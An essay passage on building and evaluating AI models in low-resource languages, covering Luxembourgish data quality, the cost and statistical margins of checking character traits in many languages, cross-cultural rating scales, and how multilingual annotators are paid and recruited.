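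English training may not carry over to small languages well enough to spare developers the high cost of making and checking data in them. Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer*, report that large commercial models are still noticeably less fluent in Luxembourgish than in neighbouring languages and often confuse it with German. Luxembourgish should be an easy case. It has only about 400,000 speakers, but it is closely related to German, borrows heavily from French, uses the Latin alphabet, and has official status and an unusually large web presence for its size.

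One reason is bad data. The researchers checked the Luxembourgish side of four collections of sentences paired with English. The share that was in another language was less than 1% in WikiMatrix, 21% in the NLLB data, 70% in KDE4 and 99.4% in CCMatrix. A developer who only counted sentence pairs would overestimate how much Luxembourgish data there is.

Philippy and colleagues used existing Luxembourgish texts as answers and had a matching instruction written for each in English, French or German. An earlier project had used a model to write the instructions in Luxembourgish, but they were often clumsy or imprecise. As examples in a prompt, the mixed-language pairs worked better than pairs entirely in Luxembourgish. The researchers conclude that transfer from other languages and local data are both needed, because transfer requires some reliable text in the language and there is too little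 of it to train on alone.

Their evidence covers tasks such as search and sorting texts by topic, not character. For character, the mixed pairs would solve only half of the problem, because news articles and encyclopedia entries can supply good Luxembourgish but don't show a frank and kind assistant reviewing a business plan. Speakers would still have to write the assistant's answers, though perhaps not the users' requests.

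### Checking every trait in every language

Testing whether a trained assistant has the intended character in every language takes more checks than testing its general quality, which needs one score per language. A character has many traits, and each can fail separately, so each has to be checked in every language. Ten traits in 30 languages require 300 checks.

The Bashkir study suggests a size for each check, namely 100 texts and three speakers. At 4 minutes per rating and $18 an hour, the whole round costs

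$$10\times30\times100\times3\times\tfrac{4}{60}\text{ hours}\times\$18=\$108{,}000$$

That is 6,000 hours of work, at $360 per check. The total is far less than the cost of writing the training data, but the developer has to pay it again for every new model. Checking all 339 of Anthropic's values in 20 languages would take 6,780 checks and cost about $2.4 million.

A hundred answers also give only a rough result. If the assistant names the main flaw in half of 100 Hindi reviews, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. For the difference between Hindi and English, it is about 14 points. Halving these margins takes four times as many answers and four times the money.

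Having judges score all ten traits each time they read an answer would save less than it seems. The assistant's review of a business plan shows its candour and kindness, but not how it refuses a dangerous request. A judge who finds an answer warm may also rate it as more honest than it is.

The scores then have to mean the same thing in each language. Zhou and colleagues point out that 3.5 stars can mark an excellent restaurant on the Japanese site Tabelog, while 4.5 on Google Maps is ordinary in the United States. Japanese and American readers might differ as much in how they score kindness. Yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the review say that the sales forecast is unrealistic?", avoid part of this problem. For tone, the developer could have bilingual readers compare the two versions, but they may react differently from people who speak only one of the languages.

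### Who does the work, and on what terms

Annotators' pay depends as much on where they live as on what they do. *GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments, paid annotators about $4.40 a day in India, $8.60 in Nigeria and $10 to $14 in Kenya, following its institution's rates for each country. If a day is eight hours, the Indian rate is 55 cents an hour, about a thirtieth of what students earned for *SEA-SafeguardBench*. The company that supplied NVIDIA's multilingual judges promises at least the local minimum wage. The easiest way for a developer to cut its budget is therefore to hire in poorer countries and pay the people whose judgment it needs less, at local rates.

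Payment per item can be worse. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), which collects exam questions in many languages, offers $0.50 to $0.70 for each question and answer, but only $50 per thousand after the first 2,000. At five cents each, people have little reason to be careful. Contributors can choose co-authorship instead, which may be worth more to a researcher than the money.

The choice of languages often depends on who is available. For *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026), a set of image captions, the researchers translated the captions into Czech, German and Romanian themselves, and a language teacher translated them into Russian. Students recruited in classes corrected machine translations in nine other languages and earned more than twice the minimum wage. This works for one dataset, but students graduate, so the same people may not be available for later work in languages such as Azerbaijani.

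The Aya project showed that volunteers can produce a lot of data in a one-time effort. They have less reason to return every few months to rate how candid a company's new model is, since this does little for their language and doesn't earn them authorship of a paper.

Paid readers look more sustainable. The 6,000 hours come to 200 per language, or about 67 for each of three readers, and cost $3,600 per language in each round. A large company can easily afford that, even for languages with few customers. It would be harder to find three suitable people in every language and keep them long enough to learn what the assistant is supposed to be like. The company would also have to bring in new readers from time to time, because people who have read thousands of the assistant's answers may stop noticing its habits.
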